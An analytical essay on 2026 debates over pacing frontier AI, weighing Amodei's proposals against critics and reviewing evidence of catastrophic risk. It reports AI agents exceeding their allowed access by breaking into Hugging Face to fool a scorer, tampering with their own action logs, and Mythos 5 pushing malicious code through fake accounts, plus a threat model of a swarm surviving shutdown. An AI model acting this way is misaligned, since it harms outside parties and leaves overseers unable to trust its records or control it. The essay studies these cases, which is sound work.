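The waiting period is the newest of the five. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without people taking part or understanding the process. He doesn't want to ban every use of AI in AI research, because companies have used models for years on routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. A wait would give people time to examine a new model before it shaped the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily begun with a 14-day wait, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

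The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has estimated how much the legal version would delay that progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The group's median estimate is that full automation of AI research would arrive about two months later than otherwise, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about three and a half to five months later. The effect is small partly because a company's researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait, so they lose only the extra help that the new one would have given.

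These numbers come from a simulation with wide uncertainty, and nobody has tried the policy long enough to check them. But they suggest that a wait of 60 to 90 days would not by itself provide the one or two years that Amodei wants. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a stricter rule, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This would also delay when an AI could sabotage the research or shape the next model to serve its own aims.

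The fifth principle requires someone to judge whether a model's safety has kept up with its abilities. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. An inspector can count chips and hours, whereas honest experts may disagree about whether a model is safe enough. But a cap would slow safe and dangerous research alike unless lawmakers exempted safety work. Lifland supports the first three principles, and thinks the government should be able to block models even though its decisions will often be contestable.

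Amodei also wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposes any weakening of the existing right to sue. Under his proposal, a company that complied with the new law could still be liable if it failed to take reasonable care. This answers the suspicion in Erick Erickson's column that Amodei wanted an approval process to replace lawsuits.

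To stop China from catching up in the meantime, Amodei would block exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, close off remote access to data centres, and protect American models from theft and copying. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* instead proposes that a body with wider legitimacy than any coalition of democracies, working alongside the United Nations, should certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. China would have more reason to accept limits from such a body than from rivals that were also trying to cut off its chips. But China would need a say in running the body, and Amodei might not accept that.

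None of this is law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to act on AI, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.

### Karpf: founders should not set the pace

Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) responded to Amodei's September essay within days. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and believes Amodei means what he writes, but he objects to letting the AI industry design its own regulation. He thinks Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise them once they got in its way.

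Karpf's best argument concerns embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf replies that the law requires those supervisors to be there, and that banks listen to them because the government can impose severe fines. Anthropic let its evaluators in voluntarily and could ask them to leave. He thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron and failed to stop its fraud.

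Karpf also worries about pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who earns a fifth as much as the people at the next desk will eventually apply to join them, and may hesitate to annoy a future employer. Matching the salaries would mean taking money from funders who are also invested in Anthropic.

A law could stop companies from expelling evaluators who find something embarrassing, and fine companies that hide evidence. It wouldn't close the pay gap between evaluators and the companies they inspect, since government inspectors also leave for better-paid jobs in the industries they inspect. Lawmakers could pay evaluators from a levy on all frontier companies and make them wait before taking a job at one they had inspected. METR's criticism of Anthropic's August risk report suggests that voluntary evaluators can be frank,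 but they may find it harder when their findings would make the company give up a product.

Karpf is less fair when he writes that Amodei "believes we ought to trust the AI industry to effectively regulate itself". In June Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block models, and in September he asked governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. Karpf's description better fits Amodei's idea of rivals agreeing on limits among themselves. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further on this point and call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

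In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a newsletter post from the same day, Karpf wrote that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". His evidence was that Amodei was very worried, but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Altman did better by that measure, since he delayed OpenAI's listing, yet Karpf doubts Altman's sincerity much more. "Cannot" also seems too strong. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the day Amodei announced his five principles and a delay to the company's next model, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter. One day's trading doesn't prove much, but investors may sometimes reward caution. Karpf needs to show only that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest will sometimes conflict, and that the public shouldn't have to depend on what Amodei does then.

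Letting public authorities decide also has problems. In the United States, they currently answer to a president who called the request for federal rules a hoax. A government that can set the pace of AI could also set it too fast, or use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Karpf could reply that voters can replace a government but not Anthropic's chief executive. In the long run, that is a strong reason to prefer public authority, though it may act too slowly if Amodei is right about the next year.

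### Yudkowsky and Soares: nobody should build it yet

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, whichever company or country made it. They don't think better rules would make it safe to build one.

The argument for binding rules starts with how companies make models. Engineers write a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the model does well on its training tasks. They don't write the model's aims, and good results in training don't show what it would pursue in very different conditions. Evolution gave people a taste for sweet food, which supplied energy, and people later invented sweeteners that supply almost none. In the same way, a model might pursue something related to what its makers rewarded but far from what they wanted.

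People can correct a weak model when they notice it is misaligned. A superintelligent one could stop them, so an alignment method has to work the first time anyone uses it on such a system. Yudkowsky and Soares think present knowledge is nowhere near good enough for that.

Yudkowsky and Soares also disagree with Amodei about the value of studying current models. One or two more years of research could be very valuable if lessons from those models carry over to much more capable ones. But if the lessons fail just when a model becomes able to resist correction, researchers could spend those years productively and still not know whether the next model was safe. Lifland is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares on this. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably need an international agreement.

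Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree on a worldwide halt. They suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit where both men work, published a draft agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The draft would therefore ban training the models that Anthropic wants governments to test, since Anthropic's June rules would start to apply at ten times that level.

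A ban on that scale would do a lot of harm if Yudkowsky and Soares were wrong. It would delay the medical advances Amodei hopes for and require governments to monitor the owners of powerful chips all over the world. A person who is nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone will readily accept both. Someone who puts the chance at 10% might also accept them, but would want to know how long the ban would last and whether it would work.

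### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with "precursor" traits listed in the bill. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it.

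The main objection is that the definitions in Bernie Sanders' proposed "superintelligence" ban are so broad that they cover systems people already use. It appears in the title of a November article in the magazine Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*.

A law against superintelligence alone would give officials nothing to enforce until somebody had built it, which would be too late if the sponsors are right about the danger. The sponsors therefore need to prohibit something earlier, but models already do some of what people used to treat as warning signs, including hacking real computers and helping to build their successors. A ban on every system able to contribute to AI research would stop a company from automating its laboratory, but it would also cover the coding assistant that a student uses for homework.

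Lawmakers could use a limit on computing power instead, as Anthropic and the draft agreement do. A company can tell in advance whether a training run will exceed the limit. But developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power, so a fixed limit would allow more capable models each year unless an agency lowered it. A low limit could also cover existing models.

The Reason article reports that Casar has since proposed a narrower measure. In November he called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. This is close to Amodei's fourth principle, but Amodei would make companies wait before using a new model to improve the next one, while Casar would prohibit AI from building better AI. Either way, lawmakers would have to decide how much help from AI is too much. Sanders still supports the broader measure. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency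 Over AI, Demands Ban*, a December Newsweek article, reports that he again urged a pause and a ban in a Senate speech.

### Whether a founder who warns may keep building

Amodei thinks it is acceptable to keep building AI because the danger depends on how people build it. In his November essay, he rejected the idea that developing AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

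He believes Anthropic reduces the danger by being in the industry, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Many people join the company because of its safety practices, and he asks them to tell the employers they turned down that this was why. He says those companies become much more interested in the practices once a few people have done this. He admits that this works best when Anthropic is in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

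Mowshowitz finds this unconvincing. Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top works to some extent even for a company that is behind, so Anthropic does not need to be first for it to work. Mowshowitz also thinks the industry's best safety practices are badly inadequate. If he is right, other companies could copy everything Anthropic does and the result would still be dangerous. The race to keep up with Anthropic would also have left less time to find something better.

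Amodei also thinks people face more risk than they need to. In a 2023 podcast interview he put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at between 10% and 25%, but he thinks the right choices could make the risks very small. Many of those choices depend on laws he is asking for, which don't exist. Suppose a ferry captain says that crossing a busy channel in fog is safe only if every ship has radar. He fits radar to his own ferry, asks the government to require it on the others, and sails tonight. He has behaved better than captains who did neither, but by his own account tonight's crossing isn't safe, and the people on the other ships didn't agree to it. Similarly, Amodei's request for regulation does not by itself justify what Anthropic builds before the regulation arrives.

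It is also hard to hold him to his promise to stop. When he made it, he did not say what evidence would change his mind, and Anthropic would judge that evidence. A regulator with the power to block training, as in his second principle, would take some of the decision about stopping away from him.

This is why Karpf thinks the decision should not be Amodei's. Under his argument, Anthropic could keep building as long as someone else had the power to make it stop. Lifland wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would let a founder who fears disaster resume work, as slowly as possible without losing the race. Yudkowsky and Soares would still forbid it, because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone even if the most careful company builds it first.

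## How strong is the evidence of catastrophic risk?

Amodei, Lifland and Yudkowsky disagree widely about what a frightened founder may do, largely because they disagree about how likely disaster is. The evidence on its likelihood comes from incidents in which models attacked real targets, measurements of how fast AI is improving, the judgement of researchers and forecasters, and the record of earlier predictions. Together, these make a large cyberattack by runaway agents much more plausible than it seemed a year ago, but they are only indirect evidence about the risk of extinction.

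### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using exercises from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents got around both restrictions, and some went on to break into Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained some private data and collected login credentials. Nobody had asked them to do any of this. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

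Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. They report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

Many of the agents had exercises that nobody could solve as intended. They soon worked out the hidden text by other means, but expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained it. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have handed in their answers days earlier.

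Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One called it "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another stopped, then resumed when a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. A few refused and left the board. Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched ever used the board, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active there when the attack took off joined in. At least 20% of the agents METR studied also wrote about tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded on a small scale. In the cases METR saw, the tampering was meant to deceive the scorer rather than people, which is somewhat reassuring, though people rely on the same records.

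OpenAI ran these tests with fewer safeguards than its customers get. It later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls could reduce a model's tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI was also not running its software for monitoring models' reasoning, which it believes would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. One of its teams had noticed in late May that agents were using the message board and the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant this was.

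Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack*, reports that Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its systems. If that is right, the damage would not have seemed minimal to Hugging Face. By late September, OpenAI had notified dozens of other third parties about its models' behaviour online, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). OpenAI still considered Hugging Face the worst case.

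The incident is strong evidence that current models, left unwatched, can carry out a sustained, coordinated attack that no person wanted. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse, whether they were part of a wider pattern, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI has partly answered the last question, reporting that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model and that the training then reinforced it.

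### Mythos 5 and the invented colleagues

Later in July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was running its own hacking exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

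AISI had given the models internet access on purpose, so they had not escaped. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules, although Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs without that fault. Nobody had told Mythos 5 to leave outsiders alone. The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets in these conditions.

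Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if AISI had made them up for the exercise. If it was simply mistaken, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the run in a simulation. During a long task, software condenses an agent's earlier work into a summary that the agent continues from. The researchers took the summary from when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.

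After about four additions, Mythos 5, when asked directly, usually answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

So the model mostly obeyed a plain prohibition, but it ignored facts from which almost anyone would have inferred one. That is a serious flaw in an agent, because nobody can list in advance everything it must not do. The replays test whether Mythos 5 stops an attack already under way, so they can't measure how often it starts one. The researchers therefore also built 100 new simulated scenarios and ran eight recent models through them. Other companies' models and other versions of Claude also attacked outsiders.

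Newer Claude models attacked less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the newer models more often recognise a test. Järviniemi and colleagues think recognition may explain part of the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5. This makes the danger harder to measure, since good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety if the model has recognised the test.

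Anthropic has had similar incidents. In four cases an outside partner told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected it to the internet. In one, 15 real systems downloaded a malicious package that Mythos 5 had uploaded, according to Forkast. Anthropic then had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe. Such attacks therefore seem to be rare. But Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's attack, because the model's bad reasoning made the attack look acceptable. Claude may have made the same kind of mistake when it reviewed the transcripts.

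In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that these incidents had different causes but that nobody was monitoring the tests in any of them. He is right, and monitoring is a fairly cheap remedy. But several organisations with unusual expertise all failed to monitor dangerous tests, which is less reassuring. A larger disaster would also require human mistakes, and the people who made them here were the ones whose job was to avoid them.

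### From one company to the whole internet

Amodei argues from the Hugging Face attack that a swarm with the same misalignment and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He fears a botnet could arrive within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027. He gives no calculation for the dates or the damage, so his argument depends on whether each step of his reasoning is sound.

He assumes that later agents will be about as willing to attack outsiders as the July agents were. OpenAI has since changed its training, extended its monitoring and put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold. If normal safeguards make an attack a hundred times less likely in any single run, a company that later runs a hundred times as many agents should still expect as many attacks as before. Other developers may not use the same safeguards, and OpenAI expects many outside models, including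 open ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

The agents would also need more skill, but perhaps not much more. July's swarm found and used flaws that the software's makers did not know about. A botnet can reuse the same break-in on many machines, because millions of devices share the same weaknesses. In 2016 the Mirai botnet hijacked hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers with a short list of factory-set passwords.

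Persisting would be harder for a swarm. July's agents depended on OpenAI's computers, and their activity dropped sharply after a large share of the runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. If its developer decided to shut it down, a swarm would have to run the model elsewhere to survive. Frontier models need racks of specialised chips, which hijacked cameras and home computers don't have. Agents could steal computing time in a data centre, where the owner is more likely to notice, or leave behind ordinary malicious programs that keep running but cannot adapt as agents do.

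The damage is the least certain part. Agents trying to pass a test could seriously damage the internet as a side effect of gathering access and computing power, which are useful for almost any task. OpenAI saw some of the July agents gathering both for the group. In 2017 malware called NotPetya, which Russian military hackers had aimed at Ukraine, spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage. Amodei is talking about at least twenty times as much.

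There is good evidence, then, for the misalignment and for much of the skill, but the persistence and the scale of the damage are conjecture. Amodei also says that such a swarm *could* be capable of this, not that it will happen. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, calls the July attack a major warning shot in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and thinks it might be the last one people get. That fear seems reasonable if it is about cyberattacks. Getting from a botnet to everyone's death takes many more steps, and none of the summer's incidents included them.

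### How fast AI is improving

A deadline of 6 to 12 months is more plausible if AI is improving faster than it used to. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to find out whether it is. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewed about fifteen people at Anthropic, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear criteria for success.

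METR's estimate uses a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

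When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4 times the old pace. Its staff suggest that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the recent rise look steeper than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. At twice the old pace, the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's deadline would bring as much progress as one to two years used to, but at 1.4 times they would bring only about 8 to 17 months' worth.

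METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff are confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and that they saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more of it over the next year. They also say that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

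In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

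Both companies' results could be accurate, because one may get more out of AI than the other. The companies may also have measured differently. A score made from benchmarks has no natural unit like a mile or a dollar, so "twice as fast" is true only if a ten-point gain means as much at the top of the scale as lower down.

Google DeepMind's report is also a company's account of itself, and Anthropic's own account needed checking. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a document that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic, in the private version, put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

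Faster progress is not itself a catastrophe. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Better models also help people who defend networks. The frightening scenario is that every improvement makes the next one come sooner, and a single year of data can't distinguish that from a one-off jump to a faster but steady pace.

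### What researchers and forecasters expect

Surveys record what researchers believe about the danger, though they are often quoted as if they measured the danger itself. The most famous one dates from late 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 10% for a question about the same outcomes resulting from humans being unable to control advanced AI. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

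The answer doubled when the wording changed, which suggests that many respondents had no settled view. They also answered before anyone had seen a swarm of agents attack a company.

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) suggests that experts disagree partly because many don't know the basic arguments. Of 111 AI experts surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's argument that some things, such as computing power, help with almost any goal, so most were unfamiliar with the argument rather than unconvinced by it.

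In April and May 2026, before the summer's incidents, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform very good professionals (those at the 90th percentile) in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The institute published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

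The question covers *every* such occupation, so these dates depend on whichever job AI is slowest to learn. Dangerous AI could arrive before then, since an AI could be extremely dangerous at hacking while still being mediocre at therapy.

Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap*, published in October, compares the views of its own staff with those of the American public. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. People at frontier companies therefore seem to differ from the public more in what they expect of AI than in how they see it now, and people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to work there in the first place.

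Forecasters have more evidence to draw on when they are asked about narrower disasters. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity how likely people are to cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that kills more than 100,000. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell back to about 0.4% if companies and governments also adopted certain safeguards. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but an OpenAI model had already done so by the time the institute published. The experts' own answers therefore imply that the risk was five times as high as they thought, and that safeguards could remove most of the increase.

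Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training models on human feedback. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

In a 2023 essay he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with no three-year limit, so he seems to have become more worried. He gives no number for "high", and like Hubinger's estimate, it isn't based on a record of similar events. But he names a cause, and the July agents behaved much as one would expect from it when they attacked another company to get a passing score. This is a reason to take his explanation seriously, but it does little to support the three years, which is a claim about how quickly agents will become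 strong enough to win.

### Past alarms and past reassurances

Sceptics often list warnings about AI that came to nothing, while people who fear AI list things it has done that people said it never would. Both sides' predictions should be judged by whether public claims definite enough to check came true in the time they implied. Warnings that came true only years later, with a different model, should not count as correct, nor should reassurances about dangers nobody has yet had the chance to encounter.

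| Kind | Claim | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | OpenAI, February 2019: people could use the full GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news and spam | OpenAI released it in stages by November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse | Wrong |
| Alarm | World Economic Forum, January 2024: misinformation, including the AI-made kind, was the top global risk for two years and could disrupt elections | Fakes circulated widely, but researchers found no evidence that they changed the American result | Wrong |
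| Alarm | Amodei, 2025: AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs in one to five years | Unemployment is under 5%, and the period lasts until 2030 | Open |
| Alarm | Anthropic, April 2026: Mythos Preview was a leap in hacking ability | Epoch AI found a real jump in exploiting flaws and an unclear gain in finding them | Partly right |
| Reassurance | LeCun, January 2022: no model would learn from text alone that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Chatbots answered such questions correctly within about a year | Wrong |
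| Reassurance | Superforecasters, 2022: a 2.3% chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Models from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal standard in July 2025 | Wrong |
| Reassurance | Simon, Altay and Mercier, October 2023: fears about AI misinformation were overblown | The 2024 elections went much as they expected | Right |
| Reassurance | AISI, before July 2026: internet access during hacking tests was an acceptable risk | Mythos 5 used it to attack real people | Wrong |

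Some of these scores are harsh. OpenAI presented the slow release of GPT-2 partly as practice for more dangerous models, and a precaution can be sensible even if the danger doesn't arrive. A single event can't prove a 2.3% forecast wrong, but the superforecasters also underestimated how quickly AI would progress on several other benchmarks in the same tournament.

Election deepfake technology worked as the alarmists expected, but it did not affect voters the way they expected. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. They thought someone could have made something similar to the rest cheaply without AI.

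Warnings about Mythos have held up best. AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview in the spring, and ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks. It completed the harder one in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic had also said in April that Mythos Preview probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released, though it called the model its "best-aligned" yet, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. Three months later, a successor model invented people to pressure a stranger.

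Vance's remark in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future is too vague to judge right or wrong, as is Sacks's phrase "doomer industrial complex". The administration's later actions reveal more. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that, after Mythos, officials discussed reviewing new models before release, an idea they had mocked when Biden's officials proposed it. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to let about 120 companies use Mythos instead of about 50. Officials who had dismissed the warnings took them seriously once they had a capable model in front of them, though by September Trump and Sacks were dismissing them again.

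Eight hand-picked claims can't yield a success rate for either side, but the two sides' failures differ in kind. The alarms were wrong about AI's effects on society, while most of the reassurances were wrong about what AI itself would be able or inclined to do. The one successful reassurance was about society. This pattern fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a capability is separate from its effects. It also suggests that people should be slow to doubt that agents will gain the skill to build Amodei's botnet, and equally slow to assume that hundreds of billions of dollars in damage will follow.

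Forecasters' track records also don't show whom to trust about extinction. When the Forecasting Research Institute checked the short-term predictions from its 2022 tournament, it found no clear link between how accurate participants had been and how worried they were about AI.

### What should change a fair-minded person's mind

Some things that could happen in the next year or two ought to make a sceptic more worried:

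- Agents attack outsiders while a company's normal safeguards and monitoring are switched on. So far the severe cases have come from tests without them.
- Agents carry on working on other people's computers after their developer has tried to stop them. This is the biggest gap in Amodei's argument.
- METR or another outsider measures a speed-up that keeps growing, at several companies, and on open-ended research as well as on tasks with clear answers.
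- A model hides its actions from the people supervising it, and not just from an automated scorer.

Others ought to make a frightened person less so:

- Newer models refuse to attack in replays like AISI's, and researchers can show that the models did not take them for tests.
- The speed-up at Anthropic fades, or turns out to come from the way METR combined the benchmarks.
- Testers remove safeguards one at a time from a swarm more capable than July's, and those that remain still contain it.
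- September 2027 arrives with far stronger agents in wide use, and none has caused even a billion dollars of damage.

A year without a major attack would be weaker evidence against catastrophic risk than many people will think. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the world is as dangerous as Amodei fears, and that such a world has a 50% chance of a major attack within the year. If no attack happens, their 20% estimate should fall to about 11%. It should fall less if companies tightened their safeguards during the year because of the warnings, since an attack would then have been less likely even in the dangerous world.

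None of this would satisfy Yudkowsky, who expects safety methods to work until a model is strong enough to resist correction, and then to fail. Researchers could test his fear most directly by studying a weaker model and publishing a prediction of how a much stronger one will behave when it has the chance to break the rules. If several such predictions in a row were right, there would be good reason to think that lessons from current models carry over to stronger ones. His case would look better if the stronger models kept surprising researchers, even in a year without disasters.

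## Does it excuse a founder that others would build it anyway?

If AI has even a modest chance of causing a catastrophe, a founder who keeps building it needs a reason. A common one is that somebody else would build it anyway. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that nobody could stop people from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

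This is the replaceability argument. Set out in full, it goes:

1. If I don't build this system, someone else will build one like it at about the same time.
2. The world will then be no better off than if I had built it.
3. Building something is wrong because of its effects only if it leaves the world worse off than it would otherwise have been.
4. So the effects of this system don't make it wrong for me to build it.

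Dario Amodei went further in November, when he wrote that a company that builds AI carefully can make the total risk lower than if the company didn't exist. A founder who argues this is claiming to have done the right thing, not just asking to be excused because his work makes no difference.

### What a careful company would have to achieve

Amodei expects the "Race to the Top" to work through competition for recruits, published safety techniques that other companies can adopt, and a public that knows enough about the dangers to oversee the industry. He says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In a 2026 blog post, Philipp Dubach splits Anthropic's founding idea into two beliefs, that powerful AI is coming anyway and that competing on safety would work. Without the second belief, Anthropic has only the usual argument that others would build powerful AI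 anyway.

For the stronger argument to succeed, a careful company's models must do less harm than its rivals' models, its example must change what rivals do, and its presence must not speed up the race much. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that four reckless companies each have a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, or roughly 12% in total. If a careful company with a 1% chance joins them, the total rises to 13%. If its example leads the rivals to cut their risks by a tenth, the total falls to 11.8%. But if the extra competition also leaves everyone less time for checks and raises every company's risk by a twentieth, the total is about 12.4%, which is higher than it would have been without the careful company.

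The result is much better if the careful company replaces a reckless one. Three reckless companies and one careful one, with the same influence, have a combined risk of 9.1%. Competition would then have to raise everyone's risk by almost a third to cancel the benefit.

So far, new companies have mostly joined the AI race without replacing existing ones. Google kept building AI after Altman and Musk founded OpenAI, and OpenAI did the same after Amodei's group left to found Anthropic. But Anthropic takes customers who would otherwise pay a rival, which may slow the rival a little.

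The evidence that Anthropic's models do less harm is mixed. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, but Anthropic's Mythos 5 behaved worse in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Newer Claude models attacked less. The evidence that Anthropic influences other AI companies is better. Altman promised to accept embedded evaluators after Anthropic did, and Amodei points out that September's White House accord recommended similar steps to the whole industry. But letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a profitable model, and it isn't clear that any rival has given one up because of Anthropic.

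Amodei concedes the effect on speed but says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Judging by METR's assessment, those sacrifices have not made the company slow.

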